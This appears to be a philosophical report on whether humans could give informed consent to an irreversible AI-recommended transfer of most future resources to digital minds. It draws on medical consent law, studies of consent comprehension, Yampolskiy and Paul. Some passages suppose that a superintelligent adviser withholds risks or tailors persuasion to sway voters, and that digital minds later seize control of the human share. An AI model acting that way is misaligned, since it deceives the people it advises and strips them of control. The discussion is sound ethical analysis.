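# Informed consent to AI-driven transitions that humans cannot fully understand

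## The decision and the medical standard of consent

Informed consent is the permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, after hearing and understanding what matters to the decision. Doctors normally need it before they operate, and researchers need it before they enrol someone in a trial. Advanced AI may raise the much larger question of whether the people alive now should agree to a future in which most resources go to digital minds, which run on computer hardware and may have interests that count morally. People could not picture this future or check it for themselves, so it is far from clear that their agreement would be informed consent.

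The transition proposal is an invented example in which AI has opened up far more energy, matter and computing power than humans have ever had. A superintelligent adviser, which is an AI system that reasons better than humans on nearly all subjects and whose advice humans rely on, recommends giving 99.99% of these new resources to digital minds and 0.01% to biological humans. People would keep what they already own. The adviser predicts that both groups will flourish. Governments put the plan to their citizens before anything starts, and nobody can undo it once it has started.

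### Where the split comes from

The percentages come from Shulman and Bostrom (2020). *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* compares three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all resources to "super-beneficiaries", and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A super-beneficiary is a being that gains far more well-being than a human does from the same resources. The paper describes nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, including the following four. Digital minds could need fewer resources than humans. In the paper's example, if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also run fast enough to live through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year. Their designers could spare them the boredom and tolerance that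 reduce human pleasure. Because software can be copied quickly, digital minds could also soon greatly outnumber humans.

The last of these routes does not fit the definition well. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that large numbers strengthen a group's claim without making any one member better at turning resources into well-being. He seems right, and the difference would matter to anyone who had to vote, because "99.99% to digital minds" could mean a few minds with lives richer than any human's or a huge number of modest ones, and agreeing to the first is very different from agreeing to the second.

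Shulman and Bostrom rate the mixed policy from two points of view. For a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, it is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything, as one would expect if well-being rises in proportion to resources. From an ordinary human perspective, they suggest, it may be at least 90% as desirable as humans getting everything, because digital minds would make total resources many orders of magnitude larger than they are today. If the new resources are ten thousand times what humanity now has, the human share of 0.01% equals humanity's present wealth. If they are a million times as much, the human share is a hundred times present wealth.

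However, the 90% figure is a judgement that Shulman and Bostrom do not derive. It suits someone whose desires can be fully met at some level of wealth. Someone who cares what proportion of the future is human could fully understand the offer and still rate it much lower.

The transition proposal differs from their paper in a few ways. It divides only new resources, while they divide resources in general. They present the mixed split as a compromise that people with different moral views could favour in advance, not as an AI's recommendation to a public. On consent, they ask whether it is objectionable to engineer digital minds so that those minds will agree to protect human privileges, but they do not discuss whether existing humans would have to consent.

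Their paper helps explain why the step would be so hard to reverse. New minds with moral status would have claims of their own as soon as they existed. If they vastly outnumbered humans, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over the property system on which humans' share depends. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be harder to keep humans and digital minds from trampling each other's interests afterwards than to describe a future in which both do well.

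A voter would not know whether digital minds feel anything at all. Shulman and Bostrom assume that suitably built AI could be conscious, but if that assumption fails for these minds, the 99.99% might do nobody any good. The voter also would not know what the minds' lives contain, what it is like to belong to a small and very rich minority among them, or whether her grandchildren would still have the 0.01%. Nearly everything she did know about these matters would have come from the adviser.

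### How medicine came to require consent

For most of its history, medicine had no concept of informed consent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, Nir Eyal (2025) quotes an ancient Hippocratic text that instructs the doctor to conceal most things from the patient and to give orders cheerfully. The change came with research, when *The Nuremberg Code* (1947) declared the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". The Code came out of the trial of Karl Brandt and others and supplied standards for judging the physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its first principle already contains most of the later doctrine. The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, must choose free of force, fraud and deceit, and must know and comprehend enough to make an enlightened decision.

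Three decades later, a US national commission explained the reasons for such rules in *The Belmont Report* (1979), which grounds consent in respect for persons. This principle requires others to give weight to the considered choices of people who can deliberate about their own goals, and to protect people who cannot. The report treats withholding information that someone needs for a considered judgement as a failure of respect, unless there is a compelling reason to do so. It lists information, comprehension and voluntariness as the elements of consent.

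The law on medical treatment reached a similar position through lawsuits. A surgeon who operates without consent may be liable for battery, and one who leaves out information the patient needed may be liable for negligence. Courts in the United States, England and Wales have also largely stopped letting professional custom determine what doctors must disclose. In each of these settings, the concern was a wrong done to an individual, a prisoner or a patient, by someone with more knowledge and power.

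### The elements of consent

Bioethicists usually break informed consent into five elements: capacity, disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. Capacity is the ability to understand and decide. Disclosure requires the doctor to share material information, which is anything that would matter to the person's decision. Edward Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, gives a risk of infertility as an example of material information, and the choice between a 16-gauge and an 18-gauge needle as an example of immaterial technical detail.

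The patient's part is to understand, and the purpose of disclosure is to make that possible. A full explanation doesn't help a patient who shares no language with her doctor, and a patient who specialises in the field may not need one. How much a patient must understand has long been disputed. Voluntariness means that nobody controls the choice through threats or deceit. Authorisation is the act of giving permission.

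Two elements of consent, capacity and voluntariness, look fairly secure in the transition proposal, at least at first. An adult who can decide about chemotherapy does not lose her capacity because an adviser is cleverer than she is. Eyal notes, however, that the level of capacity required for valid consent may vary with the intervention. No one has had to consent to an intervention like this. Nobody in the example threatens the voters, but the promise of unprecedented riches might be what bioethicists call an undue inducement, an offer so alluring that people stop reasoning properly about the risks. A generous offer does not in itself make consent defective, though, and philosophers who have examined undue inducement find that it disables people's reasoning less often than this worry assumes.

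Authorisation matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) analyses informed consent as autonomous authorisation, where an action is autonomous if the person acts intentionally, with understanding, and free of control by others. A later encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995), gives a strict definition: a person gives informed consent if and only if, with substantial understanding and in the substantial absence of control by others, she intentionally authorises a professional to do something. The definition requires "substantial" understanding because nobody could consent if complete understanding were required, and consent would be meaningless if it took only a signature.

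A patient who goes along with a plan because the doctor seems to have settled it has not authorised it. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey by Louis Harris and Associates that asked American physicians what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26% mentioned the patient's giving permission or agreeing to treatment, and only 9%, on a related question, mentioned the patient's making a choice or stating a preference. Most seem to have thought of consent as the doctor's act of explaining. The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view in *Planned Parenthood of Central Missouri v. Danforth* (1976), where it accepted that the term meant giving information about what would be done and its consequences.

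Hospitals and regulators use "informed consent" in yet another sense, in which consent is valid if it satisfies the institution's rules. Beauchamp and Faden give the example of a thoughtful minor, who may authorise her treatment autonomously but be too young for her consent to have legal effect. Conversely, an adult who signs a correctly completed form without reading it can satisfy the rules without autonomously authorising her treatment. Beauchamp and Faden hold that autonomous choice should be the benchmark for the rules, though institutions may also weigh cost, efficiency and the interests of other patients.

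They write about clinics and research, so applying the distinction to a referendum is an inference, though a straightforward one. A vote on the transition proposal could follow every electoral rule and be legally binding, yet leave open how many yes voters had autonomously authorised the plan and how many had gone along with an adviser that is usually right.

### Permission and choosing well

Jacobs, a researcher in psychiatry at Oxford, distinguishes two functions of informed consent. The first is to prevent unauthorised trespass. People have a right that others leave their bodies alone, and consent waives that right for a particular purpose, permitting an operation that would otherwise be battery. The second is to help patients see how each option affects what they care about and choose the one that is right for them by their own values.

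In another invented case, this one surgical, consent protects a patient from trespass but does little to help her choose by her own values. A woman of thirty has painful fibroids, which are benign growths in the womb. Her surgeon can remove the womb, which ends the problem but also any chance of pregnancy, or remove only the growths, which keeps that chance but may mean another operation later. He explains both options accurately, and she can repeat the explanations back to him. Nobody presses her, and she signs for the removal of the womb because she wants the pain to be over. The surgeon commits no trespass by operating, because she knows what he will do and has told him to do it. But he never asks whether she hopes for children. She does, very much, and talking about it for ten minutes would have led her to choose the other operation.

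The surgeon can also wrong the patient by operating without asking her, even if the outcome fits her values. Suppose he knows her well, guesses correctly that she would want to keep her womb, and removes only the growths while she is under anaesthetic for something else. Jacobs mentions a similar case, in which a surgeon finds an infected appendix during another operation and removes it without asking.

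In his view, consent requires the doctor only to help the patient see how the options bear on her values. Even a good consent process doesn't guarantee that she will choose in line with them, since she may knowingly act against them. Sometimes the doctor can't give even this help. Jacobs argues that psychedelic therapy is such a case, because patients can authorise it without being able to judge whether it is right for them.

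He does not discuss the transition proposal, but the distinction raises two separate questions about it. The first is whether people could give permission, so that those who carried out the plan would not be taking something without permission. The second is whether people could tell if the plan serves what they value, which would remain open even if they could give permission.

### From one patient to humanity

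One objection to applying the medical standard at all is that dividing the resources of the future looks like politics, which requires weaker consent than medicine. On this view, a fair vote would be enough. Eyal observes that changes to traffic regulations affect accident rates on a large scale, yet few people think such changes need each citizen's agreement. Voters also cannot retract a vote after casting it, whereas patients can usually change their minds and have the doctors stop, up to the moment of an invasive procedure.

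The objection has force, but Eyal's own account of when consent must be robust weakens it. On that account, consent must be more robust when an intervention is riskier, affects a person's life more, and involves more disputed values, and when the practitioner has a greater conflict of interest and less supervision. Eyal also counts the privacy of the body part, which has no counterpart here. On the other factors, the transition proposal is about as demanding a case as anyone could construct. Traffic rules are also easier to repeal than such a transition. The medical standard may not bind a political choice directly, but it is the most developed account of how someone who knows little can give real permission to someone who knows much more.

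Some of what makes the medical standard work in a hospital would be missing, however. A surgeon can quote a complication rate because other people have had the operation. Nobody has been through the transition before, so any probability a voter heard would come from the adviser's modelling. Novelty alone does not invalidate consent, since bioethicists generally accept that people can consent to early research whose side effects are unknown only because the science is young. But such research starts with a few volunteers, and investigators can stop it. *The Belmont Report* advises that radically new procedures go through formal research at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. Nobody can test a permanent settlement for the whole species on a few volunteers first.

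A patient can avoid an operation by refusing it, but a citizen who votes against an AI-driven transition still has to live with it if the vote passes.

A patient who doubts her surgeon can consult another one, and licensing boards and courts have experts who can follow the surgeon's reasoning and catch his mistakes. No human could check a superintelligent adviser's reasoning this way. The adviser might also be a digital mind, and so belong to the group that stands to receive 99.99%. Patients would expect a surgeon with a stake like that to disclose it, and sensible patients would then get a second opinion. The voters' only other source of advice might be another AI system whose reasoning they could not check either.

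## How much a person must understand

No ballot paper could hold everything relevant to the transition proposal, so somebody would have to decide what voters hear about it. Doctors face a smaller version of this problem before every operation, and courts have used three standards to decide what doctors must disclose. The professional standard requires a doctor to tell the patient what other doctors would tell her. The reasonable-person standard requires him to tell her what a reasonable person in her position would want to know, and the subjective standard what she in particular would want to know, however unusual her concerns.

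### What doctors must disclose

The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit rejected the professional standard in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). A man who was disabled after an operation on his spine had sued his surgeon, Dr Spence, for not mentioning the risk of paralysis. Spence put that risk at about 1% and thought it bad practice to tell patients, because it might scare them away from surgery they needed. The judges ordered a new trial. They doubted that doctors shared any real custom about what to disclose, and suspected that witnesses who described one would only be giving their own opinions. They also objected that following even a real custom would let doctors decide how much of a say their patients had.

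The judges held that what a doctor must disclose depends on what the patient needs to know for her decision. They defined a risk as material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would probably attach significance to it. They did not adopt the subjective standard, because doctors would then have to guess at each patient's private concerns and pay damages when they guessed wrong.

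The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) went further. Mrs Montgomery was diabetic, and there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most diabetic women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean and that this would be against their interests. The shoulders stuck, and the baby suffered a catastrophic injury from lack of oxygen. The judges kept the reasonable-person test and added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would attach significance to it. They took the addition from an Australian case about a risk of blindness in one eye, which meant more to the patient than it would to most people because she was already blind in the other.

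Courts developed these standards for cases about injured patients, and applying them to the transition proposal is an inference. The professional standard fits worst because there is no customary disclosure for an unprecedented transition. If the usual practice of AI advisers became the custom, an adviser could meet the standard by telling voters whatever advisers usually tell them.

The reasonable-person standard would give voters much more information. The judges in *Canterbury v Spence* wanted patients to hear about a treatment's hazards, the alternatives and the likely result of having no treatment. Voters would likewise need to know how likely the digital minds are to take the human share later, whether a slower or reversible plan is available, and what happens to the new resources if they vote no. According to the UK Supreme Court, whether a risk is material depends not only on its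 percentage but also on the kind of harm, its effect on the person's life and the alternatives. Even a 1% chance of humans losing their share for good would surely be material.

However, the reasonable person is harder to identify here than in a hospital. Nearly all patients think paralysis is bad, while reasonable voters could disagree about whether it is bad for humans to become a tiny minority.

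The subjective standard might suit a superintelligent adviser better than it suits doctors, because the adviser could talk to each voter for as long as she liked and ask what matters to her instead of guessing. It could tell one voter about the prospects of her religion and another about those of her grandchildren. But knowing what matters to someone also makes it easier to persuade her. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) ask whether people can give informed consent to interactions with social robots, which imitate human social behaviour. They describe a robot that people helped for nearly 30% longer when its script matched their cultural background, and they doubt that knowing about such techniques is enough for people to resist them. If they are right, a voter could hear every fact that matters to her and still not be in control of her choice.

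Both courts let doctors withhold a risk if hearing about it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not because she might refuse the treatment. An AI adviser that was sure a "no" vote would be a terrible mistake would have the same motive for withholding risks as Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician, and would be no more justified in doing so. The UK Supreme Court also accepts that a patient may choose not to hear about risks. A voter might also prefer not to hear about them, but she would be accepting them on behalf of everyone else.

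These cases concern what the doctor does. The UK Supreme Court requires doctors to have a conversation the patient can follow, and bombarding her with technical detail or routinely demanding a signature does not meet that requirement. But the doctor's duty is only to take reasonable care. A patient can still misunderstand a good explanation, and the law of negligence does not determine whether her consent is then valid.

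### What trial participants understand

Many patients misunderstand what they are consenting to. The best evidence comes from clinical trials, where researchers can question people who have just decided whether to take part. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of trial participants and the parents or guardians of participants. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) had stricter criteria. It included only studies that tested what people knew, rather than how well informed they felt, and that published their questionnaires. Of the 4,263 articles retrieved, 14 qualified.

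| What participants needed to understand | Pooled share who understood, Nguyen and colleagues | Range across studies, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 63–100% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 54–96% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 7–100% |
| Some participants might get a placebo | 53.3% | 13–97% |
| Chance decided who got which treatment | 52.1% | 10–96% |

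The ranges are so wide partly because the tests differed. The 100% for risks comes from a group who could look up the answers in the consent form, and the 7% from a malaria vaccine study in Mali. Nguyen and colleagues found that people scored lower on several topics when they had to answer in their own words, and that fewer participants could name a single risk the longer researchers waited to ask. Some participants with low scores may therefore have forgotten what they understood when they signed. The pooled figures showed no improvement over thirty years, although the analysis may have been too weak to detect one.

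Results from newer studies are mixed. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, sent questionnaires to 100 Swedish men whose doctors had invited them to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Of the 80 who replied, more than 80% understood that chance would decide their treatment, but only 12% correctly answered the question about the trial's additional risks. Results were better in *Digital Informed Consent/Assent in Clinical Trials Among Pregnant Women, Minors, and Adults*, where average scores on a similar questionnaire were between 82 and 85 out of 100.

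People are also poor judges of their own understanding. In an Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 51.4% of patients rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed high knowledge when tested. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) gave 334 healthy American adults one of three consent forms for a stroke-prevention trial and asked them to imagine they were considering joining. Participants answered 71.4% of the questions correctly on average, while 95.2% felt well informed or very well informed. Asking voters whether they understood the transition proposal would therefore be a poor test of their understanding.

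Remembering a fact is also easier than working out what follows from it. Participants in *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research* got about 90% of factual questions right, whether they had watched a video or read a form. On the one question that required an inference, about 35% of each group answered correctly. One question is weak evidence, but voters would need this ability. Someone could remember that humans get 0.01% of the new resources and never work out how little bargaining power that might leave them.

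### Whether consent requires comprehension

Faden and Beauchamp's "substantial understanding" requires a patient to grasp the material facts about her treatment. By this standard, many of the people in these studies did not autonomously authorise what happened to them. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska call present consent routines in clinical trials ethically questionable "if not explicitly flawed".

Several philosophers think that requiring full comprehension demands too much. In *Does informed consent to research require comprehension?* (2003), Gopal Sreenivasan treats full comprehension as an aim for researchers, not a minimum condition of valid consent. He thinks researchers must disclose the relevant facts and should help participants understand them, but that consent can be valid even if some participants still don't.

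In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (2015), Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum argue that the requirement to disclose facts and the requirement to understand them have different grounds. On their view, someone who asks for consent while hiding relevant facts takes illegitimate control of the other person's decision, so they must make a great deal of information available. The person consenting has to understand much less, mainly that she is giving permission and what she is permitting.

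Suppose a surgeon tells a woman that removing her womb carries a small risk of blood clots, and she immediately forgets it. Bromwich and Millum hold that her consent can still be valid, because the surgeon was honest and she knows which operation she has agreed to. If he had hidden the risk, her consent could be invalid, even though she would know no less about clots.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that consent can never be fully specific. Like Jacobs, they see consent as a waiver, but they stress that people always agree to an action under some description, and that any description could be more detailed. Agreeing to an action under one description does not mean agreeing to it under every other true description. A patient who agrees to "surgery for the fibroids" has not thereby agreed to "surgery that ends any chance of pregnancy",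 even if both phrases describe the same operation.

In *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer (2011) consider the doctor's position as well as the patient's. They argue that it would be unfair to treat a doctor as a wrongdoer because of a patient's confusion that he could not reasonably have detected. On their account, her consent permits him to proceed if he has treated her fairly and responds reasonably to what she says and does, even if her choice falls short of autonomous authorisation.

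### The argument from ordinary consent

Half the participants in clinical trials may not understand randomisation, and few people think researchers should discard their consent for that reason. This may suggest that voters' consent to the transition would be no worse, but it doesn't settle whether voters should be held to a higher standard.

One reply is that the trial participants' consent may be less secure than the argument assumes. If Pietrzykowski and Smilowska are right, the figures are a reason to fix trials and hardly justify repeating the problem on a much larger scale.

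Even if the participants' consent is valid, it has support that the voters' consent would lack. An ethics committee that understood the trial has examined its risks, and a participant who realises halfway through that she misunderstood something can leave. The fair-transaction account excuses a doctor who reasonably believes that his patient understands. That excuse would not cover a government that put the transition proposal to a vote, because it would know in advance that most voters would misunderstand important parts of the proposal.

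It also matters what people misunderstand. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* discusses Horng and Grady's distinction between two errors. In a therapeutic misconception, a participant mistakes research for ordinary care. In a therapeutic misestimation, she knows it is research but gets the size of a risk or benefit badly wrong. Horng and Grady think a misconception always matters ethically, whereas the importance of a misestimation depends on its size and the person. Underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips, for example, matters more for a professional violinist. A voter who mistook the irreversible transition for a pilot scheme would be making an error like the misconception. One who thought the risk of losing the human share was 2% when it was 3% would be making a misestimation, and her consent might well still be valid.

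If a strict standard required voters to understand everything that mattered, they might never be able to approve any transition, however good. That is a reason to ask which gaps in understanding are compatible with consent. The clinical studies cover only some of these gaps.

### Unabsorbed, unknown and ungraspable information

The clinical studies mostly measure people's failure to absorb information that others have. The trial's designers know how randomisation works and can explain it again. Emanuel and colleagues found that better writing helps. People who read a plain 14-page form answered 79.3% of the questions correctly, against 65.7% for the original 21-page form and 69.3% for a three-page version. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* compares electronic consent with paper forms across 20 studies, all of which found that people understood the electronic version at least as well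 or found no significant difference. Voters could get similar help with the parts of the transition proposal that experts understood, and they could also ask a better-informed friend.

Some information is missing because nobody has it. Perhaps not even the adviser could know whether digital minds will still respect human property in ten thousand years. People can often still consent in such cases, because they can understand that something is unknown. The UK Supreme Court treats patients as adults who can accept that treatment is uncertain and live with the consequences of their choices. Similarly, a voter who knows that nobody can predict the distant future and votes yes anyway has knowingly agreed to a gamble, though it may be a foolish one.

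The adviser might also have information that no human could grasp. Neither a clearer leaflet nor a better-informed friend would help then. We can't learn much about this case from studies of how well people understand clinical trials, because humans designed those trials and wrote the forms.

### Yampolskiy's claim

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that advanced AI would produce such information. The paper claims both "unexplainability", meaning that nobody can explain certain decisions in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible, and "incomprehensibility", meaning that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

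He illustrates the first claim with a mortgage application. A neural network rejects an applicant after weighing a hundred facts about her. If it lists all hundred with their weights, she learns nothing useful. If it lists only the two most important, she can follow the explanation, but the other 98 also contributed, and the two alone might have led to a different decision.

He supports this with a result about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits and only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Since a useful explanation must be simpler than the full model, he infers that some decisions have no explanation that is both shorter and complete.

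The mathematics is right, but its implications for consent are limited because consent has only ever required material information. Losing information is acceptable if it does not matter to the decision. Yampolskiy points out that people are black boxes who cannot explain how they recognise faces. Similarly, a surgeon cannot fully explain how he recognises a tumour by its look and feel, yet patients can consent to his removing it.

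To argue for incomprehensibility, he compares a full explanation to a mathematical proof. A chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves, but other justifications might be far too long for anyone to check. He also appeals to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system. That appeal is weak because the theorem does not show that a decision about dividing resources would resemble one of those statements, and he concedes that his translation of decisions into mathematics may not preserve their meaning.

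His more persuasive argument is that understanding some things takes a certain level of ability. He notes that people hold about seven items in short-term memory, whereas a machine might hold a trillion. He also suggests that concepts requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever scored that high. The number shouldn't be taken seriously, because IQ tests rank people against each other and do not measure how difficult an idea is. People also extend their abilities with writing, computers and teamwork. Still, it would be surprising if humans could follow every argument that a superintelligence could. His claim is plausible for some of the adviser's reasoning, but he has not shown that it holds for the parts that voters would need.

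### Whether a true summary could suffice

Suppose the adviser gives voters a short summary in which every statement is true and which covers all the material points that humans can understand. Setting aside whether voters could trust it, would the summary be enough for informed consent?

Understanding the outcome of a transition could be enough for informed consent, even if people can't follow the reasoning behind it. A beginner who asks whether to sacrifice her queen can understand that she will win if she does, and she doesn't need to follow all 12 moves because she cares about the result. Similarly, voters could understand a forecast that humans will keep their share for at least a thousand years without following the model behind it.

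The summary would help people much less if they could not understand the outcome itself. If the adviser knew that the digital minds would have lives organised around some good for which humans have no concept, it could offer only the nearest human word, perhaps "flourishing". By Manson and O'Neill's point about descriptions, people who agree to a future in which digital minds flourish have agreed to it under that description, but not necessarily under the fuller description, which they could not have understood and might have hated.

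Yampolskiy gives an example of such a gap. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may be told that a seed from her father and an egg from her mother join together in her mother's tummy. This is a decent answer, but it doesn't prepare her to decide about having a baby. The comparison with adult voters is imperfect because she also lacks the maturity for that decision, but it shows that a true and well-chosen summary can satisfy someone's curiosity without equipping them to choose.

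Deciding what belongs in the summary is also a problem. In the Australian case that the UK Supreme Court followed, the judges said that telling patients about risks normally takes no special medical skill. A lay court can therefore judge whether a patient would have cared about something the doctor left out. People could not do this with a fact that no human can grasp, because they would have to understand it to judge whether it matters. Only the adviser could tell whether the summary had left out something that would have changed people's votes.

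The adviser could at least tell voters that it has left out considerations they could not understand, that most of these favour the plan, and that a few count strongly against it. Voters can understand this disclosure. They would then be more like patients who accept an unknown risk. On Bromwich and Millum's view, that might be enough for valid permission, since the adviser would have hidden nothing it was able to convey. But voters would still find it hard to tell whether the plan served what they value.

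Voters could ask for a plan that humans can understand. Yampolskiy advises against AI systems that restrict themselves to decisions they can explain, because they would sometimes pass over the best decision, and this could reduce safety. But when a choice is irreversible, voters might reasonably accept a somewhat worse plan so that they know what they are agreeing to.

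## Outcomes that cannot be imagined before they are lived

A voter could understand every sentence in the adviser's summary and still not know what it would be like to live under the plan. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that this kind of ignorance can make a rational choice impossible. Her main example is having a first child, and her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extends the argument to other choices that change people's lives. Applying the argument to the transition proposal is this report's inference.

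### Paul's argument

Couples deciding whether to have a baby often try to imagine being parents and compare that with staying childless. They are trying to estimate what Paul calls subjective value, the value to a person of what it is like to live an outcome. Subjective value includes more than pleasure and pain, because an outcome also brings new beliefs, emotions and desires, and what it is like to have those counts too.

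To show how this method can fail, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and the eye. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Until then she could not know whether red would delight or frighten her, or how strongly. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, meaning that a person can learn what it is like only by having it. She thinks having one's first child is another example.

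Her argument has six steps:

1. People make some major choices largely by comparing the subjective values of the outcomes.
2. They estimate these values by imagining themselves in each outcome, using experiences they have already had.
3. If an outcome is epistemically transformative, their past experiences cannot show them what it would be like.
4. They therefore cannot tell what its subjective value would be.
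5. To choose rationally, they would need at least an approximate value for every important outcome.
6. They therefore cannot choose rationally in this way.

The conclusion applies to refusing as well as accepting. Someone who stays childless because she imagines parenthood would be miserable has made the same mistake as someone who has a baby because she imagines it would be blissful. Likewise, a voter who rejected the transition because she disliked the future she pictured would have no better grounds than one who supported it because she liked what she pictured.

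Prospective parents know some things about having children, such as the cost and the lost sleep, but Paul argues that the experience of having their own child may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else.

In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a woman who has a single chance to become a vampire. She would gain immortality, speed and strength, and would drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All her friends and relatives have already become vampires and tell her it is the best thing ever. But she cannot compare being a vampire with being human, because she has only ever been human. The transition proposal also offers huge benefits and a single chance to accept them, and it comes with enthusiastic recommendations. However, the woman's friends have tried both lives, while no human could tell voters what life is like after the transition.

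Paul also gives a more realistic case, in which a blind saxophonist considers retinal surgery. His surgeon might tell him the chance of success accurately and explain exactly what a working retina does, but he still would not know what seeing is like, and presumably he could not tell what playing music would be like once he could see. An article in Commonweal adds that learning to see takes work and has far-reaching effects on daily life. Sighted people can easily call the result an improvement, but that is much harder for someone who has organised his life around being blind.

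Paul discusses the implications for consent in the Afterword to the 2014 book. If consent is justified by people's ability to understand how they value the possible outcomes, they may be unable to give informed consent to a transformative outcome. This would cast doubt even on people's consent to becoming parents. The conclusion depends on that view of what justifies consent, and Jacobs's distinction between permission and choosing well limits how far it applies. The saxophonist knows what the surgeon will do to his eyes and can give permission for it, but if Paul is right, he cannot judge whether being able to see would suit him.

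### Treating unknown values as uncertainty

Decision theorists already have a method for choosing when people do not know what will happen. For each possible state of the world, a person multiplies how much she would value the result by how likely she thinks that state is, and then adds up the products. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(S given A) × U(A, S),

where S stands for each possible state of the world, U for the value or "utility" of doing A in that state, and P for her credence in the state, which is her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. She should choose the act with the highest total. Paul objects that people facing a transformative choice do not know U for one of the outcomes. In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) describes this as a "hole" where the value of the experience would normally go.

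Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that people can treat uncertainty about their own utilities like any other uncertainty. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt. She would normally list the possible states of the world, such as the agency accepting or rejecting her application. Pettigrew has her divide these states further, so that each also specifies how much she would value being a parent. Each state's description then includes its utility, so her ignorance affects only her credences. She can therefore decide without knowing what parenthood is like, as long as she can judge how likely each utility is.

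Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, supposes that 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% value it at 3, and 30% value it at −12. If a woman deciding whether to have a child has no reason to think she is unusual, she can use these percentages as her credences, and the expected utility of becoming a parent is −0.8. If staying childless is worth 0 to her, she should narrowly prefer it, even though 70% of parents value the experience positively.

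A voter could try the same thing with the transition proposal. For example, she might value keeping present arrangements at 50 and think the transition could be worth 0, 60 or 90.

| | Worth 0 | Worth 60 | Worth 90 | Expected utility of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic credences | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 57 |
| Pessimistic credences | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 42 |

The optimistic credences favour the transition and the pessimistic ones favour staying. A shift smaller than the full difference between them would change her vote. If she started with the optimistic credences and moved 12 percentage points from "worth 60" to "worth 0", staying would have the higher expected value.

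A woman thinking about adoption can ask other parents how it went, but the voter has no one to ask and no survey to consult, so she has little evidence for either set of credences. Pettigrew's method requires evidence, though not certainty. He treats claims about one's own utilities as ordinary empirical hypotheses, and he would abandon credences based on a survey if he learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from his in every other sphere.

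Sarah Moss offers another defence of Paul. She appeals to the principle that people should act only on what they know, and extends it to probabilities. Pettigrew argues that this defence fails and gives up much of what makes Paul's challenge distinctive. If Moss is right, though, the voter's difficulty is that she does not know that either set of probabilities is correct.

Pettigrew also points out that Paul's argument only applies to versions of decision theory that judge a person's reasoning as well as their choice. Suppose a man hates getting wet and thinks it will rain, but takes an umbrella only because he likes to dress as Mary Poppins would. Decision theorists who judge only the choice would call him rational, because taking the umbrella has the highest expected utility, but those who also judge his reasoning would not. A voter who copied her neighbour's vote could be rational in the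 same limited sense if it happened to be the right vote for her. But doctors inform patients to help them see for themselves which option serves their values, so the voter's reasoning matters for consent as well as her vote.

### Testimony, observation and similar experiences

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa argue that not knowing what an outcome would be like does not mean not knowing its value. For example, people who have never experienced torture know that it would be terrible. Their paper *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) describes three ways to estimate the value of an experience one has never had.

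People can use testimony to judge the value of an experience they have never had. Suppose Mary hears about a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, where customers have an extremely rare experience. Thousands have tried it, and all of them greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would value it too. People can also learn from behaviour. Someone who watches a dog bound along a beach, dive after a ball and chase a seagull can see that it is enjoying itself. Finally, people can reason from similar experiences. If Mary has hated every intensely salty food she has tried, she probably won't like Vegemite.

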